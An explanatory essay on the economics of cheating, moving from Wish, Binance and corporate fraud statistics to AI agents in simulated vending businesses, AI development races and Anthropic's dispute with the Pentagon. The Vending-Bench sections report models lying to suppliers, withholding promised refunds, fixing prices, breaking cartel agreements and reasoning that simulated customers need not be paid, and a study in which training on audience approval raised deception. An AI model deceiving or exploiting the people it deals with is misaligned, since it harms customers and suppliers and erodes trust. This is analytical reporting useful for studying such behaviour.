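Wish sold very cheap, mostly unbranded goods that merchants, many of them in China, shipped directly to shoppers. In November 2021, French authorities ordered search engines and app stores to stop listing Wish after tests found dangerous toys and electrical products. Other goods were merely flimsy, and many shoppers must have expected that from a gadget costing a few dollars, so not every poor product deceived its buyer.

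Wish's parent company, ContextLogic, was worth $14 billion when it went public in December 2020, according to Inside Retail. The share sale raised $1.1 billion (Law360's *Online Marketplace Wish Sold At Steep Discount To $1.1B IPO*). In February 2024, ContextLogic agreed to sell Wish to Qoo10, a Singaporean e-commerce company, for $173 million:

$173 million / $14 billion ≈ 1.2 percent

ContextLogic kept one asset, $2.7 billion of past losses that it could set against future taxable income, according to Bloomberg's *ContextLogic Nears $173 Million Sale of Wish to Qoo10*. At the US federal rate of 21 percent, these losses could save it up to $567 million in tax if it ever earned enough profit, which is more than the $173 million sale price of Wish.

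Those losses also mean that Wish never had the high profits that make cheating worthwhile in the window condition. Investors paid for its growth in users, but the users did not stay. In mid-2023, the finance chief, Vivian Liu, said ContextLogic expected "user acquisition and retention to remain pressured", which would reduce the number of active buyers (Retail TouchPoints). Liu blamed "intensified competition". Digital Commerce 360 (2024) names Temu and Shein as the main discount rivals and estimates that Temu spent tens of millions of dollars on advertisements during the 2024 Super Bowl. Temu and Shein also sell very cheap goods, so Wish's decline is not good evidence that shoppers moved to more careful sellers.

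### Why traders stayed and shoppers left

Traders prefer exchanges where many others already trade. Suppose somebody wants to buy $1 million of Bitcoin. A busy exchange has many sellers near the current price, so the buyer might pay an average of 0.05 percent above that price, or $500. A quiet exchange has fewer, so the buyer might pay 0.5 percent above it, or $5,000. If both exchanges charge a 0.1 percent fee, the total cost is $1,500 on the busy exchange and $6,000 on the quiet one. The quiet exchange could not win this customer even by dropping its fee. Traders would lose very little if they all moved together, but no single trader gains by moving first.

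A shopper can buy a phone case from Temu instead of Wish without anyone else switching. Marketplaces do benefit from size, because more shoppers attract more merchants, but a merchant can list the same phone case on several apps. The window condition's L, the income that remains after exposure, was large for Binance and close to zero for Wish.

Lock-in is only part of the explanation, because the two companies harmed different people. Wish's bad goods disappointed its own customers, while Binance's failures mostly harmed outsiders, such as the victims of criminals who moved money through it. Some Binance customers probably liked an exchange that asked few questions. FTX helps to separate the two effects. Like Binance's customers, its traders had a reason to stay where other traders were, but in November 2022 they began to doubt that FTX still had their money. They rushed to withdraw it, and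 FTX filed for bankruptcy within days. How exposure affects an AI developer could also depend on both how easily users can leave and whether they are the people harmed.

### How much corporate fraud comes to light

Binance and Wish are famous because their stories ended dramatically. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated how much fraud at large American companies goes undetected.

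They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large listed companies. One of its clients was Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for hidden problems. Journalists and investors also searched these companies for other scandals.

The researchers counted frauds that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies:

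share of fraud normally caught = rate of exposure at other companies / rate of exposure at former Andersen clients

For example, if frauds came to light at 6 percent of former Andersen clients and 2 percent of other companies, the normal detection rate would be one third.

The method assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues checked eight measures of actual or likely fraud from before the collapse and found no significant sign that the clients had been more dishonest. The method also assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at those clients. If it missed some, the true detection rate is even lower.

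The estimates range from 29 percent for frauds auditors helped uncover to 52 percent for cases where the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, took action. The best estimate is 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. It relies on the 21 frauds auditors helped uncover and 168 corrections of misleading accounts, because these are the problems a new auditor is most likely to find.

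Extra scrutiny might only have exposed frauds sooner. If so, the other companies should have caught up over the next few years, but the two groups did not differ significantly between 2004 and 2006.

In an average year, 3.4 percent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33, the share of frauds that come to light, gives a total of about 10 percent, including undetected fraud. "Fraud" here means an allegation that ended in a settlement of at least $3 million, since companies almost always settle before a court decides.

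### How long detected frauds had run

Dyck and colleagues also report how many frauds they observed and how many years of fraud these involved, so readers can calculate an average length.

| How the misconduct came to light | Cases | Years of misconduct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor helped to uncover it | 44 | 113 | 2.6 years |
| SEC enforcement | 122 | 369 | 3.0 years |
| Company corrected its accounts | 676 | 1,905 | 2.8 years |
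| Shareholder lawsuit | 241 | 464 | 1.9 years |

These averages may be slightly too low, because the data cover only 1998 to 2005 and some frauds began earlier or ended later. *The Prevalence and Costs of Financial Misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Koski and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 3.1 years.

A typical detected fraud therefore lasts two or three years, but a company that never stopped cheating would probably last longer. Many undetected frauds presumably end quietly, perhaps because business improves and the company no longer needs to lie. Suppose that every fraud has a constant chance each year of being exposed and a constant chance of ending quietly. If the average fraud lasts three years, about a third of frauds end each year. If a third of those endings are exposures, the yearly chance of exposure is

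1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9

A company that never voluntarily stopped its fraud would then last nine years on average before being exposed. The chance of exposure is unlikely to be constant, since a fraud becomes harder to hide as it grows, so nine years is only a rough guide.

### What companies lose when they are caught

In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied all 585 companies that federal authorities pursued for false accounting between 1978 and 2002. For the 384 with enough data, they added up the fall in share value on every day with news of the case. They subtracted fines, payments to shareholders who sued, and the amount by which the false accounts had inflated the share price. They attribute the remainder to lost reputation, meaning investors expected customers, lenders and suppliers to offer the company worse terms.

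| Source of the loss | Total for 384 companies | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | $5.0 billion | 3.3% |
| Shareholder lawsuits | $8.6 billion | 5.6% |
| Correction of the inflated share price | $37.4 billion | 24.5% |
| Lost reputation | $101.5 billion | 66.6% |

Lost reputation cost the companies about 7.5 times as much as all their legal penalties. The loss also came sooner, because share prices fell as soon as the news broke, while the authorities took more than four years on average to finish a case. The figure for lost reputation includes some costs that have little to do with reputation, such as managers' time and new financial controls. But about half of the companies failed or left the stock market before their cases ended, so the study could not measure all of their losses.

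For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, exposure took away that dollar and another $3.08, of which $0.36 was for legal penalties and nearly all the rest was lost reputation. We can combine this with the one-in-three detection rate. Compared with honest accounting, shareholders are a dollar better off on paper if the fraud stays hidden and $3.08 worse off if it comes out:

2/3 × $1 − 1/3 × $3.08 ≈ −$0.36

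With legal penalties alone, the fraud would pay:

2/3 × $1 − 1/3 × $0.36 ≈ +$0.55

False accounting is therefore unprofitable for shareholders on average only because it threatens the company's reputation, and the margin is small. Fraud breaks even at a detection rate of about 25 percent, near the bottom of the range that Dyck and colleagues estimate. Managers may still profit if they collect bonuses or sell shares before the fraud comes to light.

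This calculation also assumes that the companies regulators catch are like those they miss. If regulators concentrate on the worst frauds, the calculation will overstate the average loss. If clumsy cheats are the easiest to catch, the average length of detected frauds is weak evidence of how long skilled cheats' frauds last. Every study of detected misconduct has this problem. The Andersen method reduces it by estimating how many frauds stay hidden, but it cannot show how long those frauds last or how much the companies would lose if the frauds were exposed.

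### When outsiders bear the harm

Companies that break environmental laws seem to lose almost no reputation. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that their market value fell only by about as much as the legal penalties cost. According to a summary by Mirova, an asset manager, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 but had data on fines for only 148. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis, extended it to more recent cases and again found no significant loss of reputation on average.

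False accounting and pollution differ in many ways, so a comparison within one industry is more convincing. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) studied companies that British financial regulators had penalised. The regulators announce each case only once, with the penalty, which makes the effect on the share price easier to isolate. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, but the study found no such loss when the victims were third parties.

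Lenders and suppliers can punish a company, as customers can. A lender who has seen false accounts charges more interest, and a supplier may demand payment in advance. Pollution gives them much less reason to change their terms, because it reveals little about whether the company will pay its debts. The victims of pollution don't trade with the company, so punishment is mostly left to the law, as it was with the fines that Meta's staff weighed against income from scam ads. In a VoxEU column, Armour, Mayer and Polo conclude that regulators should impose much larger penalties when misconduct harms third parties.

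Binance's case shows how much larger penalties might need to be. Binance paid $4.3 billion, about 1.7 times the $2.5 billion in proceeds it had to hand over. If those proceeds were its whole gain, a penalty of that size would deter only a company that put its chance of being caught above 58 percent. If the chance were one in three, the rate for corporate fraud, the penalty would have to be three times the gain, or $7.5 billion. The authorities were probably more likely to notice an exchange as prominent as Binance than a typical fraud. But Binance's gain was probably also larger than $2.5 billion, because it kept many of the customers it had won while breaking the law.

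## AI agents running simulated shops

Studies of corporate fraud have to estimate how much fraud went undetected, but in a simulation researchers can read every email an AI agent sends, and often its reasoning too, so they can compare its lies with its profits. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI safety, has since 2025 run Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model manages a vending machine. Several of the highest-scoring models cheated, and press reports described the cheating as part of how they won.

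### How the game works

In the current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers online, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for its vending machine. If it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. Some suppliers overcharge or try bait-and-switch tactics, deliveries can be late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The published score is normally an average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

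The instructions tell the model that Andon will judge it "solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes a blunter line, "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". A model that cheats under these instructions may think its employer wants it to cheat, and might behave better if the instructions also told it to obey the law.

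Vending-Bench Arena puts vending machines run by several AI models at the same location. The models can email one another, trade goods and send money, but Andon scores each one separately. The agents know their rivals are also AI agents but see only human pseudonyms, and they can report misconduct to the management (TechFeed). Customers almost always buy the cheapest option.

### Whether anyone remembers being cheated

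For the original version, Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, explain how the program decides what customers buy. A language model gives each product a normal price, a normal level of sales and a sensitivity to price changes. The program then calculates daily sales roughly as

normal sales × effect of price × effect of date and weather × effect of product variety

and adds some random variation. The shop's treatment of earlier customers is not one of these factors. The page for the second version likewise names the day of the week, season, weather and price. On this evidence, a customer who never receives a promised refund neither stops buying nor warns anyone else. The window for cheating customers therefore stays open all year, and every model knows the date on which the business ends. Klein and Leffler would expect cheating under either condition.

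It is less clear whether suppliers remember mistreatment. In the original version, a language model wrote their replies from the agent's request and real information about each company. A supplier might react to an obvious contradiction but would struggle to check a lie about someone else's prices. Rivals in the Arena are AI agents that keep notes, so they can retaliate against a model that breaks an agreement.

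Vending-Bench is a good test of whether a model will cheat customers who cannot punish it, but its results are weak evidence about whether cheating would be profitable in a market where sellers have reputations. TruthMarketTwin has the same weakness, as badly rated sellers in it kept selling everything they listed.

### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model tested in February 2026, set a record of $8,018, beating the previous best of $5,478 by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When a customer complained about an expired Snickers bar, Opus 4.6 promised a $3.50 refund and then decided not to send it. In its review of the year, it listed "Refund Avoidance" as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought exclusively from them, and got a 40 percent discount.

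In the Arena, Opus 4.6 persuaded all three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. It told one of them that this would "avoid a race to the bottom", according to Inc. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and sold goods to a rival that had run short of stock, at markups of 22 to 75 percent.

Opus 4.7, its successor, invented competing quotes and paid none of the hundreds of refunds that customers requested. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refunded everyone and quoted real prices to suppliers. It did take part in some price-fixing, however. When each model played alone, Opus 4.7 earned $10,937 and GPT-5.5 earned $7,524, but GPT-5.5 earned more when they competed in the Arena.

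Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned much less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the earlier models' deception, although Opus 4.8 still joined price-fixing agreements, less often than they had. When it refused to do something unethical, it seemed to be more worried about getting caught than about doing wrong. Its business mistakes were serious:

- It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run.
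- It paid suppliers roughly twice what Opus 4.7 negotiated.
- It often left the machine mostly empty.
- In the Arena, it priced Coke well above its rivals' and kept the price there after sales stopped.

Claude Fable 5, tested in June, went back to lying to suppliers. It was the only model to propose price-fixing in its five Arena games, but it finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In Andon's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

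Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". It also reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. Its conduct in the simulation may therefore be a poor guide to how it would treat real customers, though a model that mistook real customers for simulated ones could reason the same way.

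### Opus 5 and the misplaced record

In July, Claude Opus 5 raised the single-player record to $11,182. Andon also put it in the Arena with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, TechFeed reports.

Several press reports combined the two results. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* attributed the $11,182 to a year of competition in which Opus 5 broke agreements with its rivals. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) made the same mistake. Andon's leaderboard lists the figure as a single-player score, so Opus 5 earned it without any rivals. It came second in the Arena, where it could collude with rivals or betray them.

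GPT-5.6 Sol broke an agreement almost immediately. All three models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and it proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026). Suppose that 30 customers a day would otherwise divide equally among the three machines, but that all of them go to the cheapest:

| | Bottles sold | Profit per bottle | Daily profit |
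|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the agreement | 10 | $0.65 | $6.50 |
| Undercut by one cent | 30 | $0.64 | $19.20 |

Breaking the agreement nearly triples the day's profit, about the same ratio as in the phone-charger example. But the rivals can end this advantage as soon as they notice, by cutting their own prices. Customers benefit from those cuts, since the agreement was to overcharge them.

### The models of September

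By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the single-player record with $15,515, 39 percent more than Opus 5 had earned. Astra "never lied", according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This sensibly excludes honest mistakes, but it could miss a lie that doesn't show up in the model's reasoning.

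Andon then tested three newer models, each in six games alone and four Arena games against the other two. GPT-6 Sol came close to Astra's score and won three of the four Arena games. It averaged $10,530 in the Arena, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

All three models lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these amounts for months. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier it paid $1, and the competitor matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and wrote itself a policy of not telling suppliers when they sent a shipment twice.

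Opus 5.5 did improve in one respect. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time.

| Model | Average balance playing alone | Conduct Andon reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | lied to suppliers, kept unpaid goods |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | price-fixing in every Arena game |
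| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | invented quotes, paid no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | lied to suppliers, refused most refunds |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | lied to suppliers, refused refunds, no collusion |
| Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | lied to suppliers, avoided refunds, price-fixing |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | real quotes, paid refunds, some price-fixing |
| Opus 4.8 | outside the top ten | no deception found, some price-fixing |

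Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol shrinks from $1,087 to $381 if the fees for running the models count as a business expense. A year of the game costs $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol.

### Testing the claim that dishonesty wins

The most honest models appear at both the top and the bottom of the table. Opus 4.8 paid fraudulent suppliers and left its machine empty, which would ruin any shop, honest or not, so its result is weak evidence that honesty reduces profits. Anthropic found separately that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several tests of AI agents, including resistance to hidden instructions planted by attackers. Astra, likewise, may have won because it managed its shop better, and it might have earned even more by lying.

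Refunds were probably too small to decide the rankings. If 300 customers each asked for $3.50, the price of that expired Snickers, paying them all would cost $1,050, less than a third of the $3,413 by which Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 when each played alone. Lies to suppliers could be worth more, because they affect the cost of every item. Opus 5.5's invented quote saved 35 cents a soda, or $350 for every 1,000 sodas. But the new supplier might have agreed to $1 if Opus 5.5 had simply asked. Andon found that the best models tend to get good prices by negotiating persistently or looking for better suppliers, and neither requires lying.

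None of these results compares an honest and a dishonest version of the same model, which would be a fair test. The nearest is Andon's second test of Opus 4.8, which changed how much the model reasoned before acting. The model earned much more with reasoning set to "High" instead of "Max", though still less than Opus 4.7. Andon suspects that the longer reasoning filled the model's working memory, so it had to summarise its notes more often and lost information. The comparison shows that a model's income can change a lot for reasons unrelated to its ethics.

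Researchers could run the missing test of whether cheating raises profits by adding an instruction such as "never lie, and pay every valid refund" to half of a model's games. Five games of each kind would rarely be enough. Opus 5's score has a margin of ±$2,094. If that is the standard deviation between runs, reliably detecting a $500 gain from cheating would take about 275 games with the instruction and 275 without. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model whose margin is only ±$373, would need about ten of each. Researchers would also have to check that the instruction made the model more honest without making it more cautious about prices.

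### Moloch's Bargain: training a model to win customers

In Vending-Bench, the models arrive already trained, and winning the game does not change them. A company could also train a model on whatever wins customers, as OpenAI did when it gave users' ratings more weight in GPT-4o's training. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what such training does to honesty. They used two small, freely available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling electronics, campaigning for political candidates and writing social media posts about news stories. For each task they took these steps:

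1. The model received a real product description, candidate biography or news article, with instructions to stay truthful, and wrote two competing messages.
2. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different biographies. Each of them commented on the messages and chose one.
3. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.
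4. They then had the trained and original models compete on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles.
5. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content.

El and Zou report in their summary that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of Llama. One version gained 6.3 points in sales with only a 5.7 percent rise in misrepresentation, while the other gained 5.9 points with a 14 percent rise. The summary's election figures also combine different models. The table keeps each version's results together.

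| Task and model | Audience preferring the trained model | False or misleading messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 2.3% → 2.4% |
| Sales, Llama with text feedback | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 0.9% → 1.4% |
| Elections, Llama with text feedback | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 5.7% → 7.0% |
| Social media, Qwen with text feedback | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
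| Social media, Llama with text feedback | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where El and Zou highlight a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation. In one example, the trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. Training nearly always made the models less honest, but the increases in dishonesty were small in absolute terms for sales, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular.

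Deception also explains little of the improvement in sales. With text feedback, Llama won about six more contests in every 100 but sent only about 0.3 more misleading messages. Even if each of those messages turned a certain loss into a win, they would account for only about 5 percent of the gain. Most of it must have come from something else, such as a livelier style. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no additional customers. On social media, however, the extra false posts could account for up to two fifths of Qwen's gain.

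El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent). The persuasive style therefore works outside the simulation, but the test did not show whether the misleading claims helped.

When El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies, the trained models again won more often. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18 percent on average and populist language in elections by 19 percent. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly. The harm from this kind of training therefore depends partly on what the audience likes.

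The simulated audience judged each message once, without using the product or checking the facts. El and Zou point out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication, which might make dishonest messages less successful during training. But if a company trains on clicks or purchases, those penalties might come too late, because it would record the sale well before any complaint or return. OpenAI's service blocked training on El and Zou's election material but had no comparable block for sales or social media.

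### Fifteen real businesses

Andon Labs has also published early results from *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test in which AI models devise their own businesses and compete to make the most profit with real money. All fifteen businesses listed had lost money. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742, an average of $183 per business.

| Business | Sales | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Picked Up | 4 | $177 |
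| Rescheck Desk | 4 | $134 |
| Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | $503 |
| Translated by Tomorrow | 1 | $104 |
| ClearLoad | 1 | $265 |
| The other ten | 0 | $18 to $311 each |

New businesses often lose money at first, so these figures do not show that the ideas will fail. They also do not show whether honest models did better than dishonest ones, because ten of the businesses had no customers to cheat. They show how much easier Vending-Bench is than starting a real company. A vending machine on a busy street has customers from the first day, whereas a new website has to attract strangers. Real sellers are often tempted to cheat while they are still looking for customers, for instance by buying fake reviews, as Amazon sellers did. Models in Vending-Bench have no reason to cheat in this way.

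## Competition among frontier AI developers

The models in Andon Labs' simulated shops came from companies that compete with one another for customers, investors and researchers. Each company decides how long to test a new model before releasing it. In most markets, a company that saves a few months by testing less gains only a few months of extra sales. But if the first AI developer to reach a certain level of capability can stay ahead for good, those few months could determine which company gets that lead.

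### A race that careful developers lose

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled two developers racing to complete W steps and win a prize B. In each round, a developer either takes precautions at a cost of c and completes one step, or skips them and completes s steps, where s is greater than 1. The developers also share an income of b per round from products they sell during the race.

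A developer that always skips precautions has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, including the prize. In each round, it also has a probability q of being exposed and losing that round's income.

If the prize is large and the race is short, B/W is much larger than b and c, so only the prize matters. Two careful developers finish together after W rounds and each get half the prize, or B/(2W) per round. A developer that skips precautions finishes in W/s rounds. If it beats a careful rival and avoids disaster, it earns sB/W per round and the rival earns nothing. The table shows a developer's average payoff per round, with an example where B = 10,000, W = 100, s = 1.5 and p = 0.6.

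| | Rival is careful | Rival skips precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | B/2W = 50 | 0 |
| Developer skips precautions | (1 − p)sB/W = 60 | (1 − p)sB/2W = 30 |

The developers earn more if both are careful than if both skip precautions when

B/2W > (1 − p)sB/2W, which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/s

To find out which behaviour spreads, Han and colleagues assume that developers tend to copy whoever earns more. Care then spreads if it gives the better result for a developer that is equally likely to meet either kind of rival. Adding up each row of the table, this requires

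B/2W > (1 − p)(sB/W + sB/2W), which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/(3s)

When p lies between these two limits, skipping precautions spreads even though both developers would earn more if neither skipped them. If s = 1.5, the limits are 0.33 and 0.78. In the example, two careful developers earn 50 each, and two that skip precautions earn 30 each. But skipping earns 60 instead of 50 against a careful rival, and 30 instead of nothing against one that skips, so each developer earns more by skipping precautions, whatever the other does.

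At p = 0.7, skipping precautions against a careful rival earns only 45. Two developers who trusted each other would then both stay careful, but either would earn nothing if the other skipped precautions. This holds when p is between 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67, and 0.78. In that range, reliable information about what the rival is doing could be enough to keep both careful. Between 0.33 and 0.67, they would also need a penalty for breaking a promise to stay careful.

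### Long races, reciprocity and penalties

Whether a race counts as short depends on the size of the prize as well as the time. Suppose the prize is worth $10 trillion and the developers together earn $150 billion a year from sales during the race. If the race lasts five years, the prize is worth $2 trillion per year of racing, far more than sales. If it lasts 50 years, the prize is worth $200 billion a year, and sales matter about as much.

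In a very long race, the prize hardly matters. With Han and colleagues' values, b = 4 and c = 1, two careful developers earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 each per round. Two that skip precautions earn 2(1 − p) each if nobody exposes them, so both do better by being careful when p is above 0.5. A developer that is always careful is still at a disadvantage against one that skips precautions unless p is above 0.64.

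A conditional developer, which starts out careful and then copies its rival's previous move, does better because a rival that skips precautions can take advantage of it only once. Han and colleagues calculate that this strategy beats skipping precautions whenever p is above 0.25. However, their payoff table leaves out the disaster risk that a conditional developer runs once it starts skipping precautions too. Adding that risk raises the threshold to 0.5, which is also the point at which care becomes better for both developers. Reciprocity therefore still works in a long race, but it doesn't help in a short one, because a developer that falls behind in the first round has already lost the prize.

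Exposure also deters developers from skipping precautions only in a long race. If q is 0.5, careful developers win a long race even when skipping precautions carries no risk of disaster. But q does not appear in either limit for the short race, because a developer that is exposed loses only one round's income and can still win the prize. To deter developers in a short race, a penalty would have to put the prize at risk. If s = 1.5 and p = 0.1, careful development would spread only if developers that skip precautions faced a more than 75 percent chance of losing the prize to a penalty.

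### How much depends on the assumptions

Skipping precautions can spread among developers even when it is against their own interests. The table shows how the range in which this happens changes under different assumptions. The five-developer figures come from Han and colleagues, and the others come from changing one entry at a time in the payoff table for the short race.

| Assumption | Range of p |
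|---|---|
| Original model, s = 1.5 | 0.33 to 0.78 |
| Five developers instead of two | 0.33 to 0.94 |
| Skipping precautions makes a developer only 1 percent faster | 0.01 to 0.67 |
| A careful rival wins the prize if the leader has a disaster | 0.33 to 0.54 |
| The winner gets 54 percent of the prize and the loser 46 percent | 0.33 to 0.38 |

A 1 percent advantage in speed has such a large effect because the faster developer wins the whole prize. If care did not slow a developer, careful and careless developers would finish together, and any risk of disaster would make care the better choice. The result therefore depends less on how much care slows development than on what the loser gets. The 54 percent in the last row is Anthropic's share of the combined annual revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026. If the final prize were split like that, the dilemma would almost disappear.

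The model also leaves out everyone except the developers. At a 10 percent chance of disaster, which is below the lower limit, the developers would earn more if they all skipped precautions. But if each disaster also costs outsiders ten times what it costs the developer, society as a whole would be better off with precautions whenever the chance of disaster is above 3 percent. Harm to outsiders is probably a better argument for regulation than the developers' own dilemma.

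Some developers may also have more influence than others. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models the same race on networks where a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Careful development spread more easily than in the original model, and the results suggest that regulators could influence the whole industry through a few well-connected developers. But the few frontier companies all compete with one another, which is closer to the original model.

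### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with a customer, the US military, is the clearest recent case of a developer suffering for its caution. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for either.

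On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised the concerns Anthropic had raised. Three days later, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

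Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The California court suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract after calling the company a risk.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September. It voted two to one to uphold a separate designation that bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because of an essential contract term, not Anthropic's opinions. It also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had sometimes stopped government users from completing tasks.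 The California court had found that Anthropic could not technically enforce the two bans in the military version, and that an earlier refusal at a health agency involved the ordinary commercial version.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

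If the California court is right about the motive, Anthropic might have lost less by refusing quietly. If the appeals court is right, Anthropic lost the business because of the restrictions themselves. Either way, the dispute differs from the race model because Anthropic lost sales rather than development time.

### What happened to Anthropic's business

Anthropic feared that the full set of restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Over a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the start of June (Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*)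 and about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026)).

The Pentagon agreement had been worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of revenue at the February rate. Even a loss of $5 billion would be about 6 percent of a year's revenue at the October rate. These figures probably understate what the dispute could have cost, because the California court suspended the broadest restrictions after four weeks.

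It is much harder to show that caution helped. TechCrunch reported that Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store the weekend after the designation, so some people evidently downloaded it in response to the dispute. But that ranking measures new downloads, and Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI largely to an early focus on business customers, and warns that the lead "could be fleeting". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* points to products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Many business customers may value reliability, but they also wrote to Anthropic in alarm when its principles brought it into conflict with the government.

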